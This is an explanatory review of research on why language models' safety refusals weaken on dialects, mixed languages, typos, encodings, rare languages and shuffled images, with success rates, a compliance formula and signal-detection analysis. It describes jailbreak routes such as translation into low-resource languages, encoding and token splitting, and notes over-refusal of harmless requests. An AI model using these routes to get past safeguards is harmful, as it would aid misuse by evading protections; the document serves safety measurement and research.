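# Safety failures of language models on partly understood inputs: dialects, mixed languages, slang, typos and jargon

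## Background: what safety training covers and what a model can read

A large language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Developers also train these models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. They have developed and tested this behaviour mostly in standard English, but users write in regional dialects, mix two languages in one sentence, misspell words and use slang or trade jargon. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found that a model that declines a harmful request in one form may answer it in another. They still disagree about whether the protection is weakest on text that the model barely understands or on text that it understands well enough to act on but that looks little like its safety training.

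### How a model learns to read and to refuse

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers collect an enormous body of unlabelled text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the model's weights (its internal numbers) until it predicts each next token well. Predicting the next word of a Glaswegian forum post or a badly typed product review requires some grasp of how people write there, so the model learns to read many kinds of writing as a by-product.

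Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its makers published every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by two much shorter stages of the same general kind. Other developers use text in far more languages. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first models from Apertus, a Swiss public project, were trained on 15 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages.

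A model that has only been pretrained will continue almost any text, including harmful requests. It learns to refuse during post-training, a later and smaller phase. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on sample requests paired with the replies they want, which are refusals when the requests are harmful. This makes refusals more likely after such requests. Next, people or another model compare two replies to the same request, and training shifts the model toward the preferred one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model to imitate human judgements, then tune the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs. Many developers also run red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out harmful replies so that further training can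 correct them.

Safety training is much smaller in scale than pretraining. For one 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues count about 47 days for pretraining and its follow-up stages and about nine for post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reuses most of the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 150,000 preference pairs and 2.1 million supervised examples, including 10,957 from one safety set. In Apertus 1.5, the dedicated safety set makes up 13,765 of 3,707,851 supervised text examples, or about one in 270. That count leaves out the safety training that comes later, through preference training and training on a published charter. Some of the set's sample replies refused harmless requests and a few helped with dangerous ones, so the Apertus team had one model rewrite the replies and another check them. The same supervised mixture includes 2,674 examples for Swiss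 German dialects, but they are classed as regional content, not safety.

The superficial alignment hypothesis is one possible explanation for how so little data can change a model's behaviour so much. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training brings it to the surface. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the idea measurable in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define the complexity of a task, at a given level of performance, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level, and measure how much shorter the program becomes when it can use a model's weights. For some of their tasks, which covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, a program of 151 kilobytes that used the weights was enough for strong performance. They did not test refusal. If refusal is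 a similarly small addition, it might depend on the meaning of a request, and should then hold for any input the model can understand. It might also depend partly on the wording of the training examples, and would then fail on some requests the model understands.

Those examples are mostly English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nearly 300 publications from the main computational linguistics venues and counted 118 English-only safety papers in 2024, compared with 35 that covered any other language. It also examined 24 top-ranking models with a published system report. Twenty of these supported many languages, but only five of the reports mentioned safety training and red-teaming in several languages. Developers may do more than they report, but outsiders have little information about it.

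### One request in four forms

In statistics, a distribution describes which values occur and how often. A training set's distribution is its mix of texts, such as how much of it is English news, how much is Bengali, and how often typing errors appear. Safety training has a much narrower distribution than pretraining.

The harmless question "How do I kill the ants in my kitchen?" is in standard English, which safety training covers and the model can read. A speaker from the north of England might write "How do I get shut of them ants in us kitchen?", and someone in a hurry might write "How do I klil the atns in my kicthen?" Each of these is a *near-distribution input*, meaning that it differs from the text that safety training covered but the model can still largely understand it. The same question in a language with almost no text online is a *far-distribution input*, meaning that it is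 so unlike the training text that the model understands little of it. Both terms are relative to a model, so the same sentence can be far-distribution for a small model and near-distribution for a large one.

*Comprehension* is how well the model recovers what the writer is asking. Testers have to measure it separately from refusal, for example by having the model restate the question in standard English. *Harm recognition* is whether the model, having understood a request, classes it as harmful. *Over-refusal* is the refusal of a harmless request, such as declining to answer the question about ants because it contains "kill". The dialect version of that question doesn't contain "kill", so a model that reacts to the word more than to the meaning could refuse the standard version and answer the dialect one.

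Now suppose the question concerned a neighbour's dog, and answering it would do harm. A reply that explicitly declines to help is a *refusal*. A reply that gives the harmful help is *harmful compliance*, and many papers call its frequency the attack success rate. A reply that neither refuses nor answers is a *deflection*. It is usually off topic or incoherent, such as a paragraph about dog breeds, a string of repeated phrases, or an English translation of the question with no answer. A deflection does no harm in that case, but it involves no judgement that the request was harmful, and a tester who counts only harmful replies will mistake it for safety.

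### The studies of 2023 and 2024

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first, competing objectives, arises when a prompt sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to be safe. The second, which the paper named *mismatched generalization*, arises when an input lies outside the safety training data but within the scope of the broad pretraining text, so the model's ability to follow the request carries over but its refusal does not.

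Their clearest evidence came from requests written in a standard computer encoding of text. They used 32 harmful prompts adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming work and sorted the replies into refusals, on-topic answers and "unclear" replies, a label that roughly matches deflection. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, gave on-topic answers to 3% of the plain requests and 34% of the requests in one encoded version, with no unclear replies. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3% of the same encoded requests, and 91% of its replies were unclear. It also failed on a harmless encoded control request, which is good evidence that it was safer here only because it could not read the encoding at all.

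The test used few prompts, so each one is worth about three percentage points, and in two other encoded versions GPT-4 complied with only 9% and 16%. Wei and colleagues also couldn't inspect either company's training data, so their explanation is a plausible guess about what the safety data lacked. But the result was evidence against the hope that larger models would solve the problem on their own. A larger model can read more kinds of input, and safety training may not have covered the new ones.

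*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) then tested ordinary human languages. A low-resource language has little digital text available for training. The researchers machine-translated 520 harmful requests into twelve languages, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the replies back for people to label. The table gives six of the thirteen results, ordered by the share of unclear replies.

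| Language | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Bengali | 13% | 81% | 6% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |

Refusal carried over to some languages. Harmful compliance stayed below 1% in Italian and below 3% in Ukrainian and Mandarin. The paper's best-known number, 79%, is the share of requests that drew a harmful reply in at least one of four low-resource languages. It is easy to mistake for the rate in a single language, but no single language exceeded 53%. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, presents the 79% as the result of simply translating the prompts.

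GPT-4's harmful compliance was lower in Hmong and Guarani than in Zulu, mainly because many of its replies were unclear rather than because it was more careful. Among the Hmong replies that clearly either helped or refused, about six in seven were harmful. In many of the unclear replies, GPT-4 named the language or translated the request into English. A model that can translate a request has understood at least part of it, so the unclear rate is a poor measure of comprehension. Mistranslated prompts and weak writing ability in the language could also have produced unclear replies, and Yong and colleagues did not separate these causes.

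To reduce translation errors, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages for *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. They grouped the languages by whether their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, was above 1%, between 0.1% and 1%, or below 0.1%. ChatGPT gave unsafe replies 4.3% of the time in the group with the largest share, 11.3% in the middle group and 14.9% in the group with the smallest. The corresponding rates for GPT-4 were 3.6%, 4.1% and 10.2%. In English, both models' rates were below 1%.

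The group averages hide large differences between languages. Bengali, at 28.3% in ChatGPT, raises the lowest group's average almost by itself. Swahili (7.9%) and Javanese (8.6%) were well below Thai (18.1%), which has more web text, and Swahili was level with Vietnamese, which is in the top group. Web share is at best a rough measure of what a model can read. *The Language Barrier* (2024) examined this more directly by separately scoring how often replies were harmful and how often they followed the instruction at all. In low-resource languages, replies were harmful more often and followed the instruction less often.

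All these rates were measured on models that their makers have since replaced several times, mostly 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude. They explain where the question came from but don't indicate how current models behave.

### Three rival predictions

The early results leave room for three different expectations about what happens as an input moves away from the training text.

The simplest view is that safety falls steadily as input becomes less familiar to the model. Deng and colleagues interpret their group averages this way, and *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* still describes safety as declining with a language's resources, citing among others a 2026 test of twelve Indic languages. Some support does not depend on a language's share of the web. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) compared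 six models in ten languages and found a rank correlation of −0.70 between a model's general accuracy in a language and its rate of unsafe replies. If this view is right, a dialect or a typing error should reduce safety less than a rare language does.

A rival expectation is that harmful compliance peaks at intermediate levels of alteration. *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?* (2025) proposes this for models that take images as well as text ("OOD" stands for out of distribution). On this account, mild alteration of an input suppresses refusal while the model still perceives what the user wants. Stronger alteration destroys that perception too, so the model can no longer give useful help and harmful compliance falls again. The evidence comes from altered images, and whether the pattern holds for dialect or slang needs separate testing. Harmful compliance also peaks in the middle of the GPT-4 table above,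 but this is weak support because the three columns must add up to 100%. A language with two thirds unclear replies can show at most one third harmful compliance, however the model handles harmful requests. Refusals in the same table fall almost continuously from top to bottom, so tracking refusals alone would not reveal the peak in harmful replies.

Another possibility is that the form of a request makes little difference once a model is strong. Atil and colleagues tested models in ten languages on ordinary harmful requests from a standard test set. Failure rates across the languages were between 3% and 8% for GPT-4o and between 1.5% and 6% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4, which did nearly as badly in English as in any other language. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, failed 6% of the time in English and 54% in Bengali. If capability explains that contrast, the whole problem should fade as models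 improve.

Newer results cast doubt on the simple version of this claim. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested open models in up to 60 languages. Qwen3.5-27B complied with about 0.5% of harmful requests both in English and in translation. Olmo 3.1 32B, a model of similar size, rose from 0% in English to 13.7% in translation, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B did worse in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). GPT-OSS-20B never exceeded 0.5% on the same requests, but it refused 31.8% of their harmless counterparts. That figure is probably too high, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels they checked. Even so, a flat rate of harmful compliance is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model refuses harmless requests.

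## How understanding, refusal and ability to answer combine

A model gives a harmful answer to a harmful request only if it understands the request, fails to refuse it, and then writes something that helps. An unfamiliar form of writing can weaken comprehension, refusal and the ability to answer all at once. Weaker refusal raises harmful compliance, while weaker comprehension and poorer answers lower it. An attack success rate measures only the net result, so two kinds of input can have the same rate for quite different reasons.

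### The formula and the condition for a peak

*Why Does Weak-OOD Help?*, the study of altered images that proposed a peak at mild alteration, separates these parts in a short formula. It writes s for the strength of an alteration, with s = 0 for the unaltered request:

A(s) = I(s) × [1 − r(s)] × q(s)

Here A(s) is the rate of harmful compliance, and I(s) is the probability that the model understands enough of the request to identify what the writer wants. The *conditional refusal rate*, r(s), is the probability that the model refuses a harmful request it has understood. q(s) is the probability that the model gives a usable harmful answer to a request it has understood and not refused.

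A reply can only give the harmful help requested if the model understood the request and did not refuse. The probability of harmful help is therefore the probability of understanding, times the probability of no refusal given understanding, times the probability of a usable answer given both. The formula does not require understanding and refusal to be independent, because r is the refusal rate among understood requests only. The formula holds by definition, so experiments cannot refute it and can only measure how fast each factor changes.

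The last factor, q, can fail even when a model understands the input. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested models on text split into tokens in unusual ways. When asked to repeat words split this way and correct any typos, a base model (one with pretraining only) recognised them as well as its post-trained counterpart did. But when whole instructions were split this way, the base model often answered with nonsense, probably because it was imitating what it took to be badly misspelled text.

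The factor r combines recognising harm with deciding to refuse. Suppose a model refuses 80% of the harmful requests it understands, so r = 0.80. It may recognise the harm in all of them and help with a fifth anyway, or it may miss the harm in a fifth and refuse the rest. Evaluators often cannot tell which from the replies alone.

To find where harmful compliance peaks, take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and differentiate:

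A′/A = −r′/(1 − r) + I′/I + q′/q

As an alteration grows stronger, r usually falls, so the first term, the relative gain from lost refusal, is positive. The other two terms, the relative losses of understanding and of ability to answer, are usually negative. Harmful compliance rises while the gain exceeds the sum of the two losses, and peaks when the gain equals that sum.

These are relative changes, so the starting refusal rate matters. A model that refuses 97% of the harmful requests it understands lets 3% through, and a drop to 94% doubles that. The same three-point drop from 50% raises the share let through from 50% to 53%, an increase of 6%. If an alteration improves neither understanding nor answering, harmful compliance can grow by at most a factor of 1/(1 − r), where r is the starting refusal rate. That limit is 33-fold for a model that starts at 97% refusal and 1.1-fold for one that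 starts at 10%, so carefully trained models have the most room for a peak.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. They describe one model and three inputs: standard English, a related variety the model reads well, and a language it barely knows.

| Input | Understood (I) | Not refused (1 − r) | Usable answer (q) | Harmful compliance (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 2.6% |
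| Related variety | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 15.3% |
| Barely known | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 6.0% |

From the familiar input to the related variety, the share of requests that gets past refusal grows almost sevenfold. The model can still read and answer nearly as well, so harmful compliance grows almost sixfold. From the related variety to the barely known language, the share that gets past refusal grows by a further factor of 2.5, but harmful compliance drops because understanding falls to a third of its level for the related variety and the ability to answer falls to less than half.

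In this example, the related variety produces the most harmful answers, but the barely known language has the weakest protection once the model has understood a request. The conditional refusal rate is 50% for the barely known language, compared with 80% for the related variety and 97% for the familiar one. Either input could be called the most fragile, and part of the disagreement between the rival predictions comes from mixing these two meanings. Refusal weakens steadily with distance, and harmful compliance also peaks in the middle. The 2023 GPT-4 results were somewhat similar. Harmful compliance was higher in Zulu than in Hmong, but among replies that clearly either helped or refused, the harmful share was higher in Hmong.

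Weaker protection in a barely known language can become important later, because a low harm rate that depends on poor comprehension can disappear when comprehension improves. Suppose a new version of the invented model reads and answers the barely known language as well as it does the related variety, but its developers add no safety training in that language. Harmful compliance then rises from 6% to 38% (0.90 × 0.50 × 0.85).

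The example also shows that a peak alone proves little. A well-trained model refuses nearly every plain harmful request, so its harmful compliance starts near zero. It must also end near zero, because no model can act on pure noise. Any failure in between will produce a peak, so an inverted U is compatible with almost any theory of why refusal fails. The peak's height and whether it falls on forms that people really write are more informative.

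### What altered images showed

*Why Does Weak-OOD Help?* altered images that carried harmful requests by shuffling blocks of the image, adding unrelated pictures, or blending in a second picture. It tested each alteration at several strengths on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and ByteDance's Doubao-1.6, with 150 to 200 requests per setting. GPT-4o judged whether the replies, including its own, were unsafe.

In all nine combinations of alteration and model, an intermediate setting produced more harmful replies than either the weakest or the strongest. GPT-4o's rate of harmful replies was 47.5% for unshuffled images, 60.5% for four shuffled blocks and 38.0% for 25 blocks. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 50.5% to 64.0% and then fell to 42.5%. Doubao's rate rose less, from 57.5% to 62.0%, a difference of nine replies out of 200 that could be noise.

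Only the shuffling experiment had an unaltered baseline. The tests of added and blended pictures began at a weak alteration, so they cannot show that weak alteration is worse than none. The shuffling baselines were far above zero, so those curves did not have to rise before falling. The peak for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is therefore a real finding, though a modest one of about 13 points.

The researchers then tried to measure the factors separately. They showed GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 the same requests at each level of shuffling, recorded how often the models refused, and asked them in a separate test whether each request was harmful. They also reported an average harm score for GPT-5's replies, on a scale from 1 to 5.

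| Measure | Unshuffled | 4 blocks | 9 blocks | 16 blocks | 25 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini: refused | 84.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% | 65.5% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini: judged harmful | 38.8% | 37.6% | 37.9% | 35.9% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5: refused | 97.7% | 91.1% | 90.4% | 86.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5: judged harmful | 5.6% | 21.6% | 17.4% | 16.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5: harm score | 1.45 | 2.24 | 2.06 | 1.92 | 1.73 |

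The share of requests GPT-4o-mini did not refuse more than doubled, from 15.9% to 36.9%, while its rate of correct harm judgements fell by about an eighth. Refusal weakened before understanding did, which is necessary for the harm score to peak. GPT-5's harm score rose and then declined, though at 25 blocks it was still above its starting value. Because its refusals kept falling, the decline means that the later replies were less useful or further from what the request asked for.

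However, the harm judgements are a poor measure of understanding. GPT-4o-mini refused 84% of the unshuffled requests but called only 39% of them harmful, so the harm question did not capture whatever triggers its refusals. GPT-5's rate of correct judgements nearly quadrupled when mild shuffling made the images harder to read, which the paper does not explain. One plausible reason is that GPT-5 declined to answer the harm question for many unshuffled images, and the scoring counted these non-answers as wrong. Mild shuffling would then have made the model more willing to judge, and the harm question would have partly measured refusal. Consistent with this explanation, the key phrases that GPT-5 extracted from each image also matched an annotated list better after mild shuffling, with the score rising from 0.189 to 0.239.

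In the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the researchers estimated how much understanding survived shuffling by comparing internal activations before and after it. They estimated refusal by measuring how close other activations lay to a list of 50 refusal-related words. Mild shuffling sharply lowered the refusal measure in the middle and later layers, while the understanding measure stayed comparatively stable. This evidence has a different weakness, because the researchers kept only requests that the model refused in unaltered form, which biases the test toward finding a drop in refusal.

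A comparison of four variants of LLaVA-v1.5, an older open model, supports the point about starting values. One variant, which had extra safety training, gave no harmful replies to unaltered images. Its harmful compliance rose under mild shuffling and peaked at nine blocks. The standard variants already complied often with unaltered images, so shuffling could not reduce their refusals much, and it mostly reduced their harmful compliance.

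The researchers suggest that the cause is a form of mismatched generalization, but only as an interpretation that fits their results. Their formula and measurements imply that refusal is less robust than understanding, which other differences in training could also explain.

### Written text altered to different degrees

Shuffled images are very different from dialects or misspelled sentences. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) is the closest test in text. Maddula wrote 300 harmful requests in seven forms and sent them to five small open models. A judge model sorted the replies into harmful compliance, safe response, comprehension failure and a small remainder that it could not classify. The table orders the forms by how often the models misunderstood them.

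| Written form | Comprehension failure | Harmful compliance | Safe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji added | 0.1% | 20.3% | 79.6% |
| Plain | 0.3% | 22.9% | 76.9% |
| Invisible characters | 0.7% | 17.2% | 82.1% |
| Look-alike letters | 6.3% | 16.9% | 76.3% |
| Several changes combined | 34.5% | 2.4% | 62.4% |
| Digits for letters | 36.5% | 2.4% | 60.4% |
| Encoded text | 65.6% | 0.1% | 32.9% |

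Here, harmful compliance stays near its starting level while the text is readable and falls sharply once it is not, with no peak in between. Maddula tracked each request from form to form. Of the 343 plain requests that drew harmful replies, 299 ended in comprehension failure when encoded and 34 in a safe response, so most of the apparent gain in safety came from failure to understand the request.

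The pooled figures depend heavily on Mistral 7B, which produced 85% of the harmful replies. It complied with 91% of the plain requests, so its rate could hardly rise, as with the standard LLaVA variants. The other four models started between 0.7% and 12%, so they test the peak prediction better. None showed a statistically significant rise in harmful compliance on any form. Both Gemma models refused more when the request came with emoji or invisible characters. For Gemma 2 9B, harmful compliance fell from 12.0% to below 1% on both forms, with no comprehension failures. Mild alteration can therefore strengthen refusal as well as weaken it. Several of the forms added a question frame or emoji around the request, and Maddula does not attribute the effects to any single change.

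These counts also allow a rough estimate of how often models refuse requests they understand. If every safe response counts as understood, the share of understood requests that received a harmful response falls from 22.9% in plain text to 3.8% with digits for letters and 0.4% in encoded text. On this estimate, protection improves in the most heavily altered text, contrary to the worked example. The estimate is doubtful because a short refusal counts as a safe response whether or not the model understood the request, and a model might refuse an encoded message merely because it is encoded. Pooling the models also distorts the estimate, because Mistral understood few requests in the harder forms and so contributes little to it. Among the requests Mistral did understand, it complied with at least 53% of those written with digits and 69% of those with several changes combined, compared with 91%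 in plain text.

A human annotator agreed with the automatic labels on 93 of 100 randomly chosen replies, but on only 15 of 25 chosen from borderline cases between safe response and comprehension failure. The automatic judge tended to label replies as comprehension failures when the annotator labeled them safe. The study used compressed versions of small models and took one reply per request, so its comprehension rates may be lower than those of current leading models.

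*Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) tested how models handle derogatory speech in Bangla and found a pattern closer to the predicted peak. Comprehension was 89.1% in the usual script, 83.8% in Latin letters and 76.2% with irregular spacing. The rate at which derogatory language got through rose to 95.5% in Latin letters and fell to 68.7% with irregular spacing. The researchers read the replies and attributed the fall to confusion and nonsensical completions. However, Latin letters and irregular spacing are different kinds of change, so the three conditions do not form a single scale of strength.

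Other studies cover only the rising part of the curve. *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (2025) tested 460 harmful requests in English, in a mixture of two languages, and in the same mixture with phonetic spelling. The difference in harmful compliance between English and the phonetically spelled mixture was 1.80 standard deviations for Llama, 1.08 for ChatGPT and 0.74 for Gemma. It was below 0.18 for Mistral, which already complied often in English. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that random changes amounting to 5% of a request's length raised the success rate of harmful requests by up to about 11 to 21 percentage points in models with safety training, given 25 tries per request. Their main experiments used only this strength. Ordinary typing errors seem to have milder effects. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), such errors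 changed the refusal decision for 9% of harmful requests, almost as often toward refusal as toward compliance.

Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, kept the words the same and varied, in small, measured steps, how far their division into tokens departed from the usual one. Accuracy on harmless questions fell smoothly as the distance grew. On a harmful request, Llama 3's score for harmful help rose and then levelled off or fell, while OLMo 2's seemed to keep rising, perhaps because OLMo 2 retained more of the meaning. We would expect this from the formula, but the test used only one harmful request and models of at most 7 billion parameters.

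The shape of such a curve also depends on how the tester scores replies. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes tests in which heavy character noise led a model to reply that the text made no sense. The scoring method counted the reply as harmful because it contained no stock refusal phrases. This kind of scoring can make harmful compliance appear to rise where the noise is heaviest, even though the model has only failed to understand the text.

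### The trouble with counting only understood requests

An obvious remedy is to test comprehension separately and then compare refusal rates only among requests the model understood. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this for one model and explains why the result should be interpreted cautiously.

One study translated one of two parts of each harmful request into Chinese or Spanish and compared how often Gemini 2.5 Flash refused. In a separate test, the study asked the model to state the request in each prompt, and it recovered both parts in 70% of cases. Across all requests, the choice of which part to translate changed the refusal rate by 5.3 percentage points in each language. Among requests that Gemini had understood in both versions, the difference was 4.6 points for Spanish and 6.0 for Chinese. Limiting the comparison to these requests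 changed the result only slightly, but it left only about 130 of the 190 requests.

Altering requests affects which ones the model understands, so the conditional refusal rates before and after the alteration cover different requests. For example, a model might receive 100 harmful requests, 50 blunt and 50 veiled. In standard English it understands all of them and refuses every blunt request and 60% of the veiled ones, so its conditional refusal rate is 80%. If the same requests are written in a dialect in which it can follow only the blunt ones, it refuses all 50 of those and the rate rises to 100%. The rate rises because the veiled requests are no longer counted, even though the model is no more careful with any request than before.

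A paired design, like the one Zhou and colleagues used, reduces this problem by comparing only requests that the model understood in both forms. Those requests are easier, so the result may not hold for the rest. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the paired comparison as a check on their main one. For the same reason, a tester who reports the conditional refusal rate should also report the overall rates of harmful compliance, refusal and comprehension failure.

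### Refusing less, or telling requests apart less well

A fall in refusals of harmful requests has two possible meanings even when the model understands everything. The model may have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may have become more reluctant to refuse anything. Signal detection theory, a method long used in psychology, separates these. It needs two rates: H, the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F, the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The formulas are

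d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the centre of a normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.05) is −1.64. We can imagine that each request gives the model a stronger or weaker impression of harm, and that the model refuses when the impression passes a threshold. The impressions from harmless and harmful requests then form two overlapping bell curves. *Discriminability*, d′, is the distance between their centres. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres. The model is biased against refusing when c is positive and towards refusing when c is negative.

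The next table shows three ways a model's refusal rate for harmful requests could fall from 95% to 80%. The model initially refuses 5% of harmless requests. The numbers are again invented.

| Case | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.29 | 0 |
| Harmless refusals unchanged | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Harmless refusals rise | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Only the threshold moves | 0.80 | 0.007 | 3.29 | 0.80 |

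A test with only harmful requests would show the same 15-point loss in all three cases, but the cases need different repairs. If only the threshold has moved, training the model to refuse more readily can restore the original rates. In the case where d′ is 1.68, a model trained to refuse 95% of harmful requests again would also refuse about 48% of harmless ones. When harmless refusals stay at 5%, the model has become somewhat worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and also refuses less readily. A tester who looked only at the steady 5% might conclude that the model's ability to tell them apart had not changed.

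Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied these measures to 13 models. They kept the requests fixed and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Average c was 0.30 when the instructions stressed refusal and 0.55 when they stressed answering, and every model shifted in the same direction. Average d′ varied less across the kinds of instruction, from 2.25 to 2.46. More detailed instructions lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36 and left d′ almost unchanged. Stricter prompts therefore raised refusal rates mostly by making the models more willing to refuse.

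Gupta and Tanwisuth changed only the text around the request, so their results don't show whether an unfamiliar form of the request itself has the same effect. *Mood Matters* (2026) offers suggestive evidence about form. It varied the grammatical form of requests and found the highest refusal rates for harmful imperatives (100%) and declaratives (98%). These forms also had the most refusals of harmless requests, at 25% and 30%. For declaratives, these rates give a d′ of 2.58 and a c of −0.76, which indicates a strong readiness to refuse. If the grammar of standard requests makes a model readier to refuse, a variety with different grammar could lower refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. A test that used only harmful requests could make the model seem less able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

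The method has limits. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 makes z infinite, so Gupta and Tanwisuth add half a case to each count and one to each total. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) makes the same correction. The usual formulas also assume bell curves of equal width. And d′ measures harm recognition only indirectly, because it describes how well refusals separate the two kinds of request. A model could recognise harm perfectly and still have a low d′ if it often helped anyway.

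Poor comprehension can distort both d′ and c. Suppose the earlier model with H = 0.95 and F = 0.05 can read only 30% of requests in some language. It judges those exactly as before and answers the rest with off-topic text. If every reply is counted, H falls to 0.285 and F to 0.015, so d′ falls from 3.29 to 1.60 and c rises to 1.37. Both changes come entirely from the requests the model can't read. A signal detection test on dialects or rare languages therefore has to include harmless requests in the same form and measure comprehension of both harmful and harmless requests. Maddula's experiment had no harmless requests, so it gives no estimate of d′ or c.

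### Measuring distance

This all assumes that inputs can be ranked by how altered they are or how far they are from the training text. Shuffled images are easy to rank, since an image shuffled in 25 blocks is more altered than one shuffled in nine. Glaswegian, Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English) and medical jargon have no such common unit. If a researcher calls a type of input near-distribution because a model complied with harmful requests written that way, the claim that near-distribution inputs cause the most harmful compliance is true by definition. Distance therefore has to be measured independently of harmful compliance.

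Counting changed characters or tokens doesn't depend on whether the model refuses, but the count may have little to do with what the model understands. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) tested whether a model still retrieved the same fact when a question was split into tokens in unusual ways. The number of token edits predicted this poorly. Similarity between the model's internal activations for the usual and unusual versions predicted it better, scoring 0.68 to 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. So two inputs with the same number of edits can differ greatly in how much they change the model's internal activations.

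Internal similarity is still a partly circular measure, however, because the activations come from the same model whose failure needs explaining, and some of them directly affect whether it refuses. If an alteration changes the refusal-related activations, that change both increases the measured distance and reduces refusals, so the correlation between the two doesn't explain the failure. Researchers can reduce this risk by fixing the measure in advance with harmless text or by taking it from a different model.

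*Finite-context Indexing of Restricted Output Space for NLP Models Facing Noisy Input* (2023) notes that experts disagree about how much character noise people can read through without trouble. A test at a single noise level may therefore use text that people can't understand either, and a model's errors on such text are weak evidence about its robustness. For this reason, the study tested several levels.

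Even when a study tests several levels of alteration, the position of a peak in harm depends on the units. If a researcher measures alteration by the square of the number of changed letters instead of the number itself, the peak keeps its height but moves along the axis. The claim that harm peaks at mild alteration therefore means little across different kinds of alteration, unless "mild" is defined by something they share.

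Comprehension of harmless requests is probably the best common measure. A tester can write ordinary questions in each form and rank the forms by how often the model answers or restates the questions correctly. The model has no good reason to refuse these questions, so the ranking avoids the problem that may have affected GPT-5's harm judgements. Some of the link between this measure and harmful compliance is still automatic, since a model that understands 30% of harmful requests cannot comply with more than 30% of them, so the informative comparison is between forms that the model understands about equally well.

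That ranking covers only distance from what the model can read. Whether an input is near-distribution also depends on its distance from the safety training, which may have covered one form more than another even if the model reads both equally well. *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?* formally defines each distance as the smallest difference between an input and any example in the relevant training set, but uses them only as concepts because companies don't release their safety data. When developers publish their training data, as the makers of Olmo 3 did, researchers can calculate the distance from the safety training directly and test whether it predicts refusal among inputs that the model understands equally well.

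## Typing errors and what they do inside the model

Typing errors are the easiest near-distribution input to study because a tester can add a known number of them to any sentence and compare the model's replies to both versions. Human readers will usually agree that the meaning has not changed. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, distinguish accidental misspellings from deliberate ones, which people use for emphasis, to show that they belong to a group or region, or to get a message past a content filter. Most experiments on language models imitate accidental misspellings.

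### How a model reads a misspelled word

A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has most common words in its vocabulary but few of their misspellings, so a misspelled word usually reaches the model in fragments. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "young" is a single token, but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". Neither fragment is related to youth, so the model has to work out the intended word from both fragments and the surrounding words.

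To measure how well models do this, Tsuji and colleagues gave them dictionary definitions and asked for the word, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". They kept only definitions that a model answered correctly, then inserted one random letter or digit into the most important word of each. Gemma 2 still got 86% right with 2 billion parameters, 93% with 9 billion and 95% with 27 billion.

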